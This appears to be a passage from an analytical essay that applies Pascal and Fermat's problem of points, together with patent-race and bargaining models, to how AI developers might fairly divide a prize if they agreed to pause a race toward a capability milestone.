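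Friedman considers a deal in which China catches up and a deal in which the United States stays ahead. In principle, the follower could also catch up and pay the leader for the ground it gains. In the two-company example, a follower that drew level would have to promise the leader 62.5% of the prize if it won, to restore the leader's expected share to 81.25%. Two companies could write such a contract because they can both measure the prize in money. It would be much harder for two governments, since a country that gave up its lead and then lost the race would have to rely on a more powerful rival to pay, and money might not make up for the loss of security.

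## Choosing the milestone and measuring the distance left

Pascal's gamblers knew that the third win ended the game. AI developers have no such rule and would have to set one before they could count the steps left. A lead is worth more near the finish, so the leader will want a milestone that is almost within reach and the follower will want one that is years away.

### What the finish line needs

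All the developers must be racing to the same milestone. If one company is trying to automate coding and another is trying to build a robot that can run a factory, both can win, and their chances of winning don't add up to 100%. Outsiders also need a test they can run to measure the distance left, or each developer would be measuring its own.

Reaching the milestone first must also be worth something. Suppose the developers had agreed in March 2026 to race to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI agents play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. They would all have had the same finish line, and an independent foundation verifies the scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model reached 99.9% in September, in the more favorable of two test setups. But the race continued, and by November 17 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above OpenAI's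 best model overall, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, describe what a real prize might be. AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If AI research sped up a lot, the same delay could put one company far ahead of everyone else in ability. That company might then gain a big advantage in hacking or persuasion, or enormous economic power. Fist and Khan consider this plausible but still speculative.

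The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there is a finish line. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) refers readers to a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people at most tasks. If they are right, a developer's earnings depend on its products and customers, not on crossing a line first, so the distance rule would have nothing to divide.

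### Two candidate milestones

The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones that could be used. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI company reaches the first, the *Automated Coder*, when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second, *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, is AI that matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

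Automated Coder is the nearer and more concrete of the two, but it depends on a choice that no company is likely to face, so an auditor can't observe which option a company would prefer. Two companies could also give different answers about the same AI, because the one with better engineers would be more reluctant to lose them. A reader of the AI Futures Project forecasts objected that layoffs are a terrible metric because of labor laws, and suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. An auditor could check that in the accounts, but a company that runs its own models sets their price itself.

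Most of the benefit of automating coding would come later, from faster research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses an example in which getting from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI takes 18 months at full speed. The first company to automate coding might extend its lead in that time, but its rival would also have that time to overtake it.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI would bring a much larger prize, but it is harder to test for. A reader of the AI Futures Project forecasts pointed out that the milestone's definition doesn't specify what "virtually" means. On the forum version, *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a commenter asked whether visual and spatial tasks count, and doubted that AI would match expert architects or mechanical engineers soon. A developer whose models are weak at such tasks would want the definition to exclude them.

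Observers already disagree about how capable existing models are. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Ethan Mollick, a business professor, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

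Negotiators could replace both definitions with a fixed set of private tasks. For example, the milestone might be completing 95% of a set of unpublished engineering projects at a stated cost, as judged by outside graders. Everyone would then have the same milestone, and outsiders could run the test. The developers would still have to argue about whether 95% on those projects is worth winning. Fist and Khan hope that concrete thresholds will help people who disagree about AI's future compromise on when to slow down, since those who think a threshold is out of reach give up little by accepting it. Such a compromise is less likely when the threshold also determines how much money each party gets.

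### Points on an index

Once the developers have chosen a milestone, they have to measure how far they are from it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one number. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 points and its growth at 15 points a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would be about 7.5 points. In the group's model, every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points.

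The index is reasonably good for comparing developers. Measuring the distance left is harder because nobody knows which score corresponds to the milestone, and the growth rate could change before anyone reaches it.

Even which model is ahead depends on how they are compared. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis index, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had 60, and trailing only Fable 5.2. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads only at maximum effort. One setting lower, the two models tie at 62. Astra is better at scientific research workflows and robotics, while Fable is better at physics reasoning and factual knowledge, so a different weighting of the tests could put either company in front.

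Index points are also not steps. In Pascal's game every round won brings a player equally close to the end, and a point on a benchmark doesn't work that way. These are verified scores on ARC-AGI-3 in its standard setup:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
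| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The first two scores come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the third from ARC Prize, and the last two from Mowshowitz's reviews of Astra and Fable. The best score rose by about seven points between March and July, and the next 55 points took about two months. Anyone who treated points as equal steps in July would have estimated that the remaining 92 would take more than four years.

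The forecaster Benjamin Todd made a similar mistake with other benchmarks. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Counted in doublings, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose more from March to July (almost four doublings) than from July to September (three). Doublings can't measure progress near the top of the scale, because a score of 79% can't double.

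A score also depends on how the tester runs the model. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the other setup, it also keeps its reasoning from one request to the next, and its best score rises from 62.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the higher figure. Zeng and colleagues built software that has a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. The software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public version of the test from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model. A developer could gain most of a benchmark's points this way without necessarily getting much closer to automating research, so a contract would have to specify the setup as well as the test.

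### Task lengths and months

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. Fist and Khan cite METR's estimate that time horizons double every seven months.

Doublings of the time horizon seem closer to equal steps than benchmark points do, but they also lack a clear endpoint. The AI Futures Project considers it unclear what time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Suppose the leader's negotiator says that an AI that can do a month's work is enough, and the follower's negotiator insists on a year's work. The difference is a factor of twelve, or about 3.6 doublings, which adds 25 months to the distance at seven months per doubling. The forecasters also disagree about how much the doublings will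 speed up.

They now prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the AI companies. They assume that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. If U is the uplift today, U* is the uplift at the milestone and d is the doubling time, then

months left = d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder. The distance is then 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4, which would shorten the distance to 13 months. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly a lower bound for the present uplift, which would lengthen the distance to 44 months.

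Months are the most convenient unit for the distance rule because they apply to any milestone and let us compare developers. But they come from a forecast, so somebody has to choose the forecaster. If the shares depended on employees' opinions about their own productivity, those opinions would affect how billions of dollars were divided, which is a good reason to let outside auditors test the internal models.

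### How reliable the forecasts are

Median dates for Automated Coder within the AI Futures Project range from 2027 to 2030, according to *How to pace the US frontier*. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, but over the next quarter Kokotajlo's median moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028. Fist and Khan report that METR, using a simple model, estimates that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

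In August the AI Futures Project estimated the date in three ways, from time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, and got similar answers. The group finds this somewhat encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs for all three estimates and acknowledge that they may have been biased toward confirming what they already believed.

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected models to reach a time horizon of three hours at 80% reliability by the end of the year, but models reached it in April. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Things they said would happen in six months tended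 to take six to 18 months.

Forecasts have been more accurate over shorter periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters underestimated the result by 20 percentage points. A forecast that is too slow makes the milestone look too far away, which gives the leader too small a share. The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction, since by its own estimate the world has moved at 70–90% of the speed in its scenario *AI 2027*.

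### Who is ahead, and by how much

The leading American companies are currently very close to each other. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on the ECI. If this reflects their real positions, the distance rule would divide the pot about equally between Anthropic and OpenAI, and they would have little to argue about. But public models do not show either company's unreleased progress, and a few months of it would change the shares considerably.

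The gap between the United States and China is larger. *How to pace the US frontier* puts it at about four to eight months, and the AI Futures Project later cited a gap of about seven months on the ECI. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Catching up would take longer than the gap itself because much of China's progress comes from copying American algorithms and training on the outputs of American models.

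The distance rule should use the estimate of four to eight months, because the rule depends on who would have won if the race had continued, and in that case China could have kept learning from American models. The one-year estimate is relevant to how long the United States could pause alone without losing its lead.

### A six-month lead

A six-month lead, in the middle of that range, is a useful example. In this example, each developer takes two months on average to complete a step, but nobody can predict exactly when the next step will come. Because the developers are equally fast, each is equally likely to complete the next step. That step is therefore one round of the interrupted game, and the formula applies.

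A leader two months from the milestone needs one more step, and a follower eight months away needs four. The follower wins only if it takes the next four steps in a row, which has a probability of 1/16, so the leader gets 15/16 of the pot, or 94%. With the same six-month lead, the leader's share is 79% if it is 12 months from the milestone, where the two need six and nine steps, and 69% if it is 36 months away, where they need 18 and 21.

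If the pot is $100 billion, mistaking 12 months to the milestone for 36 would cost the leader about $10 billion. The size of the lead also matters. Estimates of the American lead range from four to eight months. At 12 months from the milestone, a four-month lead is worth 71% of the pot and an eight-month lead 85%, so negotiators who accepted that range would still have a gap of 14 percentage points to settle.

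Developers who can't agree on a distance could average the shares that each possible distance would give. If they consider 2, 12 and 36 months equally likely, the leader should get the average of 94%, 79% and 69%, which is 80%. Using the average distance of about 17 months would give it only 76%, because a very close finish raises the leader's share more than a very distant one lowers it.

### How long is a step?

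The two-month step was an assumption. Shorter steps make the leader's share larger, and longer ones make it smaller:

| Leader's distance | One-month steps | Two-month steps | Six-month steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 98% | 94% | less than one step |
| 6 months | 93% | 86% | 75% |
| 12 months | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| 36 months | 75% | 69% | 61% |

At 12 months from the milestone, the leader loses 18 percentage points when the steps are lengthened from one month to six. Both developers' average speeds stay the same, but luck plays a larger part. With 12 one-month steps to go, a developer's many small delays and successes largely cancel out, and its arrival time has a standard deviation of about 3.5 months. With two six-month steps to go, the arrival time depends on just two events, and the standard deviation is 8.5 months. A follower that is six months behind therefore has a much better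 chance of overtaking when the steps are longer.

The normal approximation shows how distance and luck work together. If the lead is L months, the leader's distance is D months and a step takes s months, the leader's share is approximately

Φ(L / √[s(2D + L − s)]).

Longer steps and a longer distance both make the fraction smaller. The leader's share falls to about 69% if the step triples from two months to six, or if the distance triples from 12 months to 36. A follower that fails to secure a more distant milestone could therefore gain about as much by negotiating longer steps.

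None of the measures of distance determines the length of a step. A doubling of the time horizon takes seven months, but negotiators could also count half-doublings. The spread of the forecasts doesn't determine the length either. A step should reflect only the luck that could put one developer ahead of the other, and most of the uncertainty about whether coding will be automated in 2027 or 2030 is about how hard the problem is, which affects both developers.

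The leader would probably argue that AI progress is steady because it comes from more computing power and many small improvements. The follower would point to breakthroughs that changed the order of the companies. Both could find evidence. Fist and Khan note that Epoch's index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, while Anthropic's documentation suggests that its recent Mythos models set a new, higher trend.

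It might be better to look at how much gaps between developers have changed in the past. Between two equally fast developers, the gap would typically change by about five months in a year with one-month steps, seven months with two-month steps and twelve months with six-month steps. Amodei's remark that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart seems to be evidence for short steps, and so for giving the leader a large share. But gaps can also stay small because followers copy what the leader has just done. In that case today's lead is likely to shrink, so it would be worth less than the formula suggests.

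## Correcting the shares for developers who move at different speeds

Pascal and Fermat treated every round as the toss of a fair coin. The shares for a six-month lead were calculated on the same assumption, that both developers complete steps equally fast. But developers differ in computing power, staff and the models they can use for their own research. If the follower is faster, the fair-coin rule gives it too small a share.

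Let *p* be the chance that the leader completes the next step. Pascal's simple average then becomes a weighted one:

v(a, b) = p · v(a − 1, b) + (1 − p) · v(a, b − 1).

The mathematician Johann Bernoulli solved this version in a letter to his colleague Montmort in March 1710, according to Koornwinder and Schlosser (2012), in *On an identity by Chaundy and Bullard. II. More history*. Using Fermat's imaginary rounds, Bernoulli calculated the leader's chance of taking at least *a* of the n = a + b − 1 rounds that could remain:

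C(n, a) pᵃ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵃ + … + C(n, n) pⁿ.

Suppose the leader needs two more steps and the follower needs three. If both are equally likely to complete the next step first, the leader's share is 68.75%. If the follower is faster and the leader's chance of completing the next step first, p, is 0.4, the leader's share falls to 52.5%, so its one-step lead barely makes up for its lower speed.

Montmort's 1713 book also has a formula that doesn't need the imaginary rounds. It adds up the leader's chances of finishing when the follower has taken no further steps, one step or two. Here the sum is p² + 2p²(1 − p) + 3p²(1 − p)², which is again 52.5%.

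### From speed to chances

Suppose the leader completes steps at random times, at an average rate of *x* a month, and the follower at a rate of *y*. In any short interval their chances of completing a step are in the ratio x to y, so the chance that the next step is the leader's is

p = x / (x + y).

*Stake-governed tug-of-war and the biased infinity Laplacian* (Fu, Hammond and Pete, 2026) describes the same rule in Lee and Wilde's 1980 model of research competition. In that model, a developer's chance of success in the coming week does not depend on how long it has already been working. No developer therefore carries unfinished work into the next step.

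A leader that takes three months per step on average, against a follower's two, has a p of 0.4. Other speeds give these shares:

| Follower's speed compared with leader's | p | Leader's share, needs of 2 and 3 | Leader's share, needs of 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.67 | 88.9% | 95.5% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| 1.5 times | 0.40 | 52.5% | 66.3% |
| Twice | 0.33 | 40.7% | 53.9% |
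| Three times | 0.25 | 26.2% | 36.7% |

With needs of two and four, the follower has to be about 2.2 times as fast as the leader to have an even chance.

Speed matters more when the milestone is far away, because a faster developer has more time to use its advantage. If the leader needs 20 more steps and the follower needs 21, the leader's share is 56% at equal speeds but 13% when the follower is 1.5 times as fast. Developers who stop early in a race should therefore worry more about measuring speed than the lead.

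A negotiator can also easily count speed twice. The leader that needs two three-month steps and the follower that needs three two-month steps are both six months from the milestone on average. If the negotiator puts both companies two steps away because their months are equal, and then applies a p of 0.4 because the follower is faster, the leader gets 35% instead of 52.5%. Months measured at each company's own pace already include its speed, so the negotiator has to convert them back into that company's steps before applying p.

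### More than two developers

With three equally fast players, each has a one-in-three chance of winning any round. In 1654 Pascal and Fermat discussed a game in which the first player needs one more round and the other two need two each. Three more rounds are sure to decide the game, and those rounds have 27 possible outcomes. The first player wins the game in 17 of them and each of the others in 5, so they should receive 17/27, 5/27 and 5/27 of the pot.

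Pascal at first thought the counting method failed here. If the second player wins two of the three imaginary rounds and the first player wins one, both have reached their targets. Splitting the pot in all such cases would give the first player 16/27. Fermat replied that the player who reaches the target first wins, whatever happens in later rounds. The problem never arises with two players, because they can't both reach their targets within a + b − 1 rounds.

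This means that two AI companies can't settle their shares without considering the others in the race. If all companies work at the same speed, one that is a step from the milestone has a 75% chance of winning against a single rival that needs two steps, but only 63% against two such rivals. If it works twice as fast as each of the two, it has a 50% chance of completing the next step first, and its chance of winning, and so its share, rises to 81%.

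Jacobs extends the calculation to any number of players with unequal chances. Each player has a colour and a tube that holds one ball for each round the player still needs. Balls drawn from an urn go into the tube of their colour, and a player's share is the chance that its tube fills first. The mix of colours in the urn represents the players' speeds, and the lengths of the tubes represent their remaining distances.

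### Past progress as evidence of speed

Under the fair-coin rule, the score matters only because it determines the number of steps left. When speeds can differ, the score also matters because a company that has completed more steps in the same time is probably faster.

Suppose nobody knows p at the start, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. This is called a *uniform prior*. After the leader has won *w* rounds and the follower *l*, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the leader wins the next one at (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). At 8–6 in a race to ten, that is 9/16. Every further round changes the estimate. The follower's chance of winning the next five in a row is

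7/16 × 8/17 × 9/18 × 10/19 × 11/20,

or about 3%, and its chance of winning exactly four of the five is 12.2%. The leader wins in all other cases, so its share is 84.8%, compared with 81.25% for a fair coin. One of Jacobs's ways of drawing balls gives the same result. The urn starts with one ball of each colour, and every ball drawn goes back with another of its colour, so at 8–6 the urn holds nine of the leader's balls and seven of the follower's.

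Setting p at 9/16 would give the leader 88.1%, which is too much because the leader may have been lucky and the follower may really be as fast or faster.

Three races with the same remaining distances now have different divisions:

| Race to | Score | Fair coin | Learning from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2–0 | 81.3% | 92.9% |
| 10 | 8–6 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| 100 | 98–96 | 81.3% | 81.6% |

At 98–96 the players have shown that they are almost equally good, but at 2–0 the leader may be much better. The proportions of the score therefore matter again, as they did for Pacioli, but as evidence about the future rather than as a claim to payment for past work.

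The starting assumption affects the result. A negotiator who is already fairly sure that the companies are equally fast, as sure as if each had won nine earlier rounds, would give the leader 83.0% at 8–6.

A head start is more of a problem. If the leader had taken four steps before the follower entered, the follower has won six of the ten rounds since then. The same calculation using those ten rounds gives the leader only 65.4%. Two companies could agree exactly on their positions and still get results almost 20 percentage points apart because they disagree about when the race began. Recent progress is probably better evidence than old progress, since companies' budgets and methods change.

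### Effort that depends on position

So far each developer has had a fixed speed. In practice a company can hire more people or buy more chips when it falls behind, or decide the race is no longer worth the money. Economists who model patent races disagree about whether the leader or the follower tries harder.

Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) found that the leader makes more effort, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Their main model is a tug of war, in which a win for one side cancels a win for the other, so only the size of the lead matters. As Fu and colleagues describe it, the firms invest heavily when they are nearly level, and much less once one is well ahead. Harris and Vickers found that the same holds, under certain conditions, in a race where each firm has its own distance to cover, which is closer to the interrupted game.

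In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, a 1985 working paper published as an article in 1987, Grossman and Shapiro study two firms that must each complete two equally difficult stages. The firm that finishes the first stage first is closer to the prize, so it has more reason to hurry, while the other firm would only draw level by finishing that stage. The leader therefore always works harder than the follower, and if the follower draws level, both speed up. In their simulations, the follower never increased its effort after falling behind.

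The effect on the shares is moderate as long as the follower keeps going. If costs rise with the square of a firm's speed, and there are no fixed costs or interest, Grossman and Shapiro's equations give the leader a 60% chance of completing the next stage. Its chance of winning the race is then 60% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80%, compared with 75% under the fair coin. In the two-company example with needs of two and four, giving whichever company is ahead a 60% chance at every step raises the leader's share from 81.25% to 88.2%.

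The follower may also give up, which is most likely when fixed costs are high, the prize is small or interest rates are high. The leader's share then rises to 100%. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) argue that a follower stays in only if it can hope to become the favorite. A follower that cannot jump ahead will quit even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. Applied strictly, the distance rule would give such a follower nothing, so a follower in negotiations would have a strong incentive to insist that it had been planning to carry on.

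*An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by dropping the assumption that unfinished work counts for nothing. In its model, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends on both its current effort and the knowledge it has built up. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can ease off because that knowledge still raises its chance of success. The follower works harder, and the gap closes.

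In one of Doraszelski's simulations, the leader wins 85.6% of the races that end almost immediately. In longer races, this falls to 71.8% as the follower catches up. The leader remains the favorite throughout, which is why it can slow down. If the two-company example worked this way, with the company behind having a 60% chance of taking each step, the leader's share would be 73.4%.

Some evidence supports this pattern. Doraszelski cites studies of the disk drive and high-end computer industries in which firms that trailed the leader innovated more or tried to catch up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback if the player won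 or tied. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often. A follower that always chose the unsafe option against a leader that always chose the safe one would move 1.5 times as fast, which lowers p to 0.4.

The experiment is weak evidence about position, though. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether higher risks and personal attitudes to risk changed behavior, and found no support for either effect. They looked at position afterwards, and its effect depended on the player's own choice in the previous round. The opponent's last move predicted behavior more reliably, since players tended to answer an unsafe choice with one of their own.

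AI companies carry over code, data and trained models from one project to the next, so Doraszelski's assumption seems to fit them better than a fresh start at every step. But the model has an exception for *increasing returns*, where each addition to a firm's knowledge helps more than the last. In that case, a follower with little knowledge works less than the leader at first and tries to catch up only once it knows enough. AI that helps build better AI could produce increasing returns.

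### AI that speeds up AI research

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the period between two milestones from the AI Futures Project's forecasts, Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. With the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the beginning. The period takes 18 months at full speed, and the second half of the progress takes only the last three. By Gan's equations, a developer six months behind on the same path, with no help from the leader, would be 29% of the way through when the leader finished.

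Suppose the ten steps of the two-company example covered this period evenly. The company at eight steps would then work about 1.6 times as fast as the one at six, even with the same number of chips. The leader would have a 61% chance of taking the next step. Recalculating that chance after every step gives the leader 87.8% of the pot instead of 81.25%. Gan's figures are illustrative, and a weaker speed-up would raise the leader's share less.

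Speed-ups have already begun. A METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

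Other measures of the speed-up are harder to convert into steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Its models are improving only about twice as fast, so using lines of code to set p would greatly exaggerate the company's speed.

AI changes the shares only if it speeds up one developer more than another. If it doubles the speed of both, p stays the same. There are signs of a difference, but they are hard to compare. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace mainly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed it. FutureSearch notes that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's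 thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. Each company sets its own thresholds, so this doesn't show that Google's research is slower. If the leader had doubled its speed while an otherwise equally fast rival had gained nothing, p would be 2/3, and a leader that needed two when its rival needed four would be entitled to 95.5%.

### Copying, distillation and theft

A follower also learns from the leader. It can read published research, hire people who know the leader's methods, or use *distillation* (training its own model on the outputs of a better one). Gan's follower advances through both its own research and such spillovers, which close about 11% of the remaining gap each month.

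In Gan's calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from spillovers. The follower starts out at about 62% of the leader's speed, but its own research alone would bring it to only 11% of that speed. If the leader needs two and the follower needs four, the leader would get about 93% of the pot with spillovers and more than 99% without them. Nobody has measured the 81% directly. It is the value at which Gan's model reproduces the AI Futures Project's estimate that China, about six months behind, would take a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

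Spillovers are largest when the gap is wide and disappear when it closes. They can bring a follower level with the leader, but the follower needs its own research to get ahead. A follower that depends entirely on copying could therefore have a model almost as good as the leader's and still have little chance of reaching the milestone first. Measuring only its remaining distance would greatly overstate the strength of its position.

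Theft, by contrast, can close the whole gap at once. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against foreign intelligence services, and warns that China could obtain superhuman AI right after an American company builds it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the follower in the two-company example steals the leader's work now and catches up. The leader's share is then 80% of 81.25% plus 20% of 50%, or 75%. The group adds that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead at the level where it matters most.

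If copying were free and immediate, neither developer would gain much by being first. Doraszelski finds that the race then turns into a waiting game, in which both firms do too little research because each benefits from the research the other pays for. This waiting would slow both developers down without clearly favoring either.

Leaders can limit some of these spillovers by keeping their methods secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival negotiating over p would want to see that evidence, so the companies might have to let an auditor examine them both and publish only their relative speed.

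## Allowing for danger, cost and aversion to risk

Stopping a dangerous AI race, unlike stopping a game of chance, can create value, because it avoids the cost of further racing and may protect the prize from an accident. A developer's chance of winning still indicates what it could expect if the race continued, but someone must also decide how to divide the value created by stopping.

A developer's *no-deal payoff* is what it can expect if the race continues without an agreement. The *surplus* is what an agreement yields beyond the sum of the no-deal payoffs. Suppose the two companies that need two and four steps are racing for $100 billion, and racing has a 20% chance of causing an accident that ruins the prize for both. The leader has an 81.25% chance of winning if there is no accident, so its no-deal payoff is $65 billion and its rival's is $15 billion. If they stop and finish safely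 later, they have the full $100 billion, so the surplus is $20 billion.

At a 20% risk, the leader should accept any share above $65 billion, and its rival should accept anything above $15 billion. They can therefore agree on any split that gives the leader between 65% and 85%, including the 81.25% it gets under the distance rule. Without the danger, that would be the only split neither had a reason to refuse, because the leader would insist on at least 81.25% and its rival on at least 18.75%. The lead rule gives the leader 57.1%, and the leader would do better to race than accept this unless the risk was at least 30%. For an equal split, the risk would have to be at least 38%.

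### Nash's bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) proposed a way to pick one division from such a range. He starts from what each side would get without cooperation and sets three conditions for a fair bargain. There must be no other bargain that both sides would prefer. If the two sides' positions are interchangeable, they must gain equally. And if they would choose a bargain from a list of options, they must still choose it when some of the other options are removed.

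Nash proved that the only bargain that meets these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If a dollar is worth the same to both companies however much they already have, this means splitting the surplus equally. Gains of $10 billion each have a product of 100, compared with 96 for gains of 12 and 8, and 75 for gains of 15 and 5. The leader therefore gets $65 billion plus $10 billion, or 75% of the pot, and its rival gets 25%.

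The general formula takes a few lines. Let V be the value of the prize, r the chance that racing ruins it for both, and c what each developer would spend on racing. From here on, p is the leader's chance of winning the whole race rather than the next step. The no-deal payoffs are

leader: p(1 − r)V − c

follower: (1 − p)(1 − r)V − c.

If the pot equals the prize, the surplus is V minus the sum of these payoffs, or rV + 2c. The leader receives its no-deal payoff plus half the surplus:

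p(1 − r)V − c + ½(rV + 2c) = p(1 − r)V + ½rV.

Dividing by V gives the leader's share,

½ + (p − ½)(1 − r).

The costs cancel because they are equal. The danger shrinks the part of the leader's share that exceeds one half:

| Chance that racing ruins the prize | Leader's share if p = 75% | Leader's share if p = 81.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 81.25% |
| 20% | 70% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

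At zero risk, this is the distance rule. If racing is certain to ruin the prize, being ahead is worthless, so the developers split the gains equally.

The developer that would have spent more on racing gets less than the formula gives, because it saves more by stopping. If racing would cost the leader $30 billion and its rival $10 billion, the leader receives $10 billion less.

A disaster could also do damage far beyond the loss of the prize. If the extra damage is equally bad for both developers, it increases the surplus without changing the division. If it is worse for one of them, that developer gets less. At a 20% risk, a leader that would lose $100 billion in a disaster while its rival would lose $40 billion receives $6 billion less. This feature of the rule is unattractive because it rewards a developer for having little to lose.

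### Why split the surplus equally?

The companies could instead divide the surplus in proportion to their no-deal payoffs. In the example, the leader would take 81.25% of the $20 billion surplus and end up with 81.25% of the whole pot, as it would under the distance rule. A leader would probably propose this and argue that its lead makes its signature worth more.

The follower can answer that its refusal to sign would destroy the whole $20 billion surplus, just as the leader's would. Nash's second condition expresses this idea, but it assumes that the two sides bargain equally well. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, gets an equal split from a model in which each side chooses how tough to be. The side with the larger share loses more if the talks break down, so it has less reason to be tough. The model gives an uneven split if one side has greater bargaining strength.

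A leader that takes a fraction β of the surplus gets a share of p(1 − r) + βr. With a 20% risk, each additional tenth of the surplus adds two percentage points to the leader's share of the pot. The companies can therefore disagree strongly about β without disagreeing much about the final shares, unless the risk is high.

### Different beliefs, different safety records and a smaller pot

The formula assumes that both developers have the same estimate of the risk, r. Suppose the leader thinks the risk is 40% and its rival thinks there is none. The least the leader would accept is then $48.75 billion, and the least its rival would accept is $18.75 billion. Splitting the rest equally gives the leader 65% of the total. If their beliefs are reversed, the leader gets 85%.

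Worrying about the danger therefore costs a developer money. Both developers have a reason to play down the risk during negotiations, even if that risk is why they are negotiating. This would be difficult for Anthropic because its chief executive has described the dangers in public at length.

Two developers may also agree about the risks but differ in how safely they work. If r₁ is the chance of ruin when the leader wins and r₂ the chance when the follower wins, the leader's share is

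½ + ½[p(1 − r₁) − (1 − p)(1 − r₂)].

In the two-company example, a leader with a 10% risk facing a rival with a 50% risk gets 81.9% of the pot. If the risks are swapped, the leader gets 61.9%. A safer developer gets more because its victory would be more likely to produce value. An auditor would have to estimate both risks, since each company would claim to be safer.

The pot may also be smaller than the prize. If an agreement preserves only a fraction k of the prize's value, the leader's share of the pot becomes

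½ + (p − ½)(1 − r)/k.

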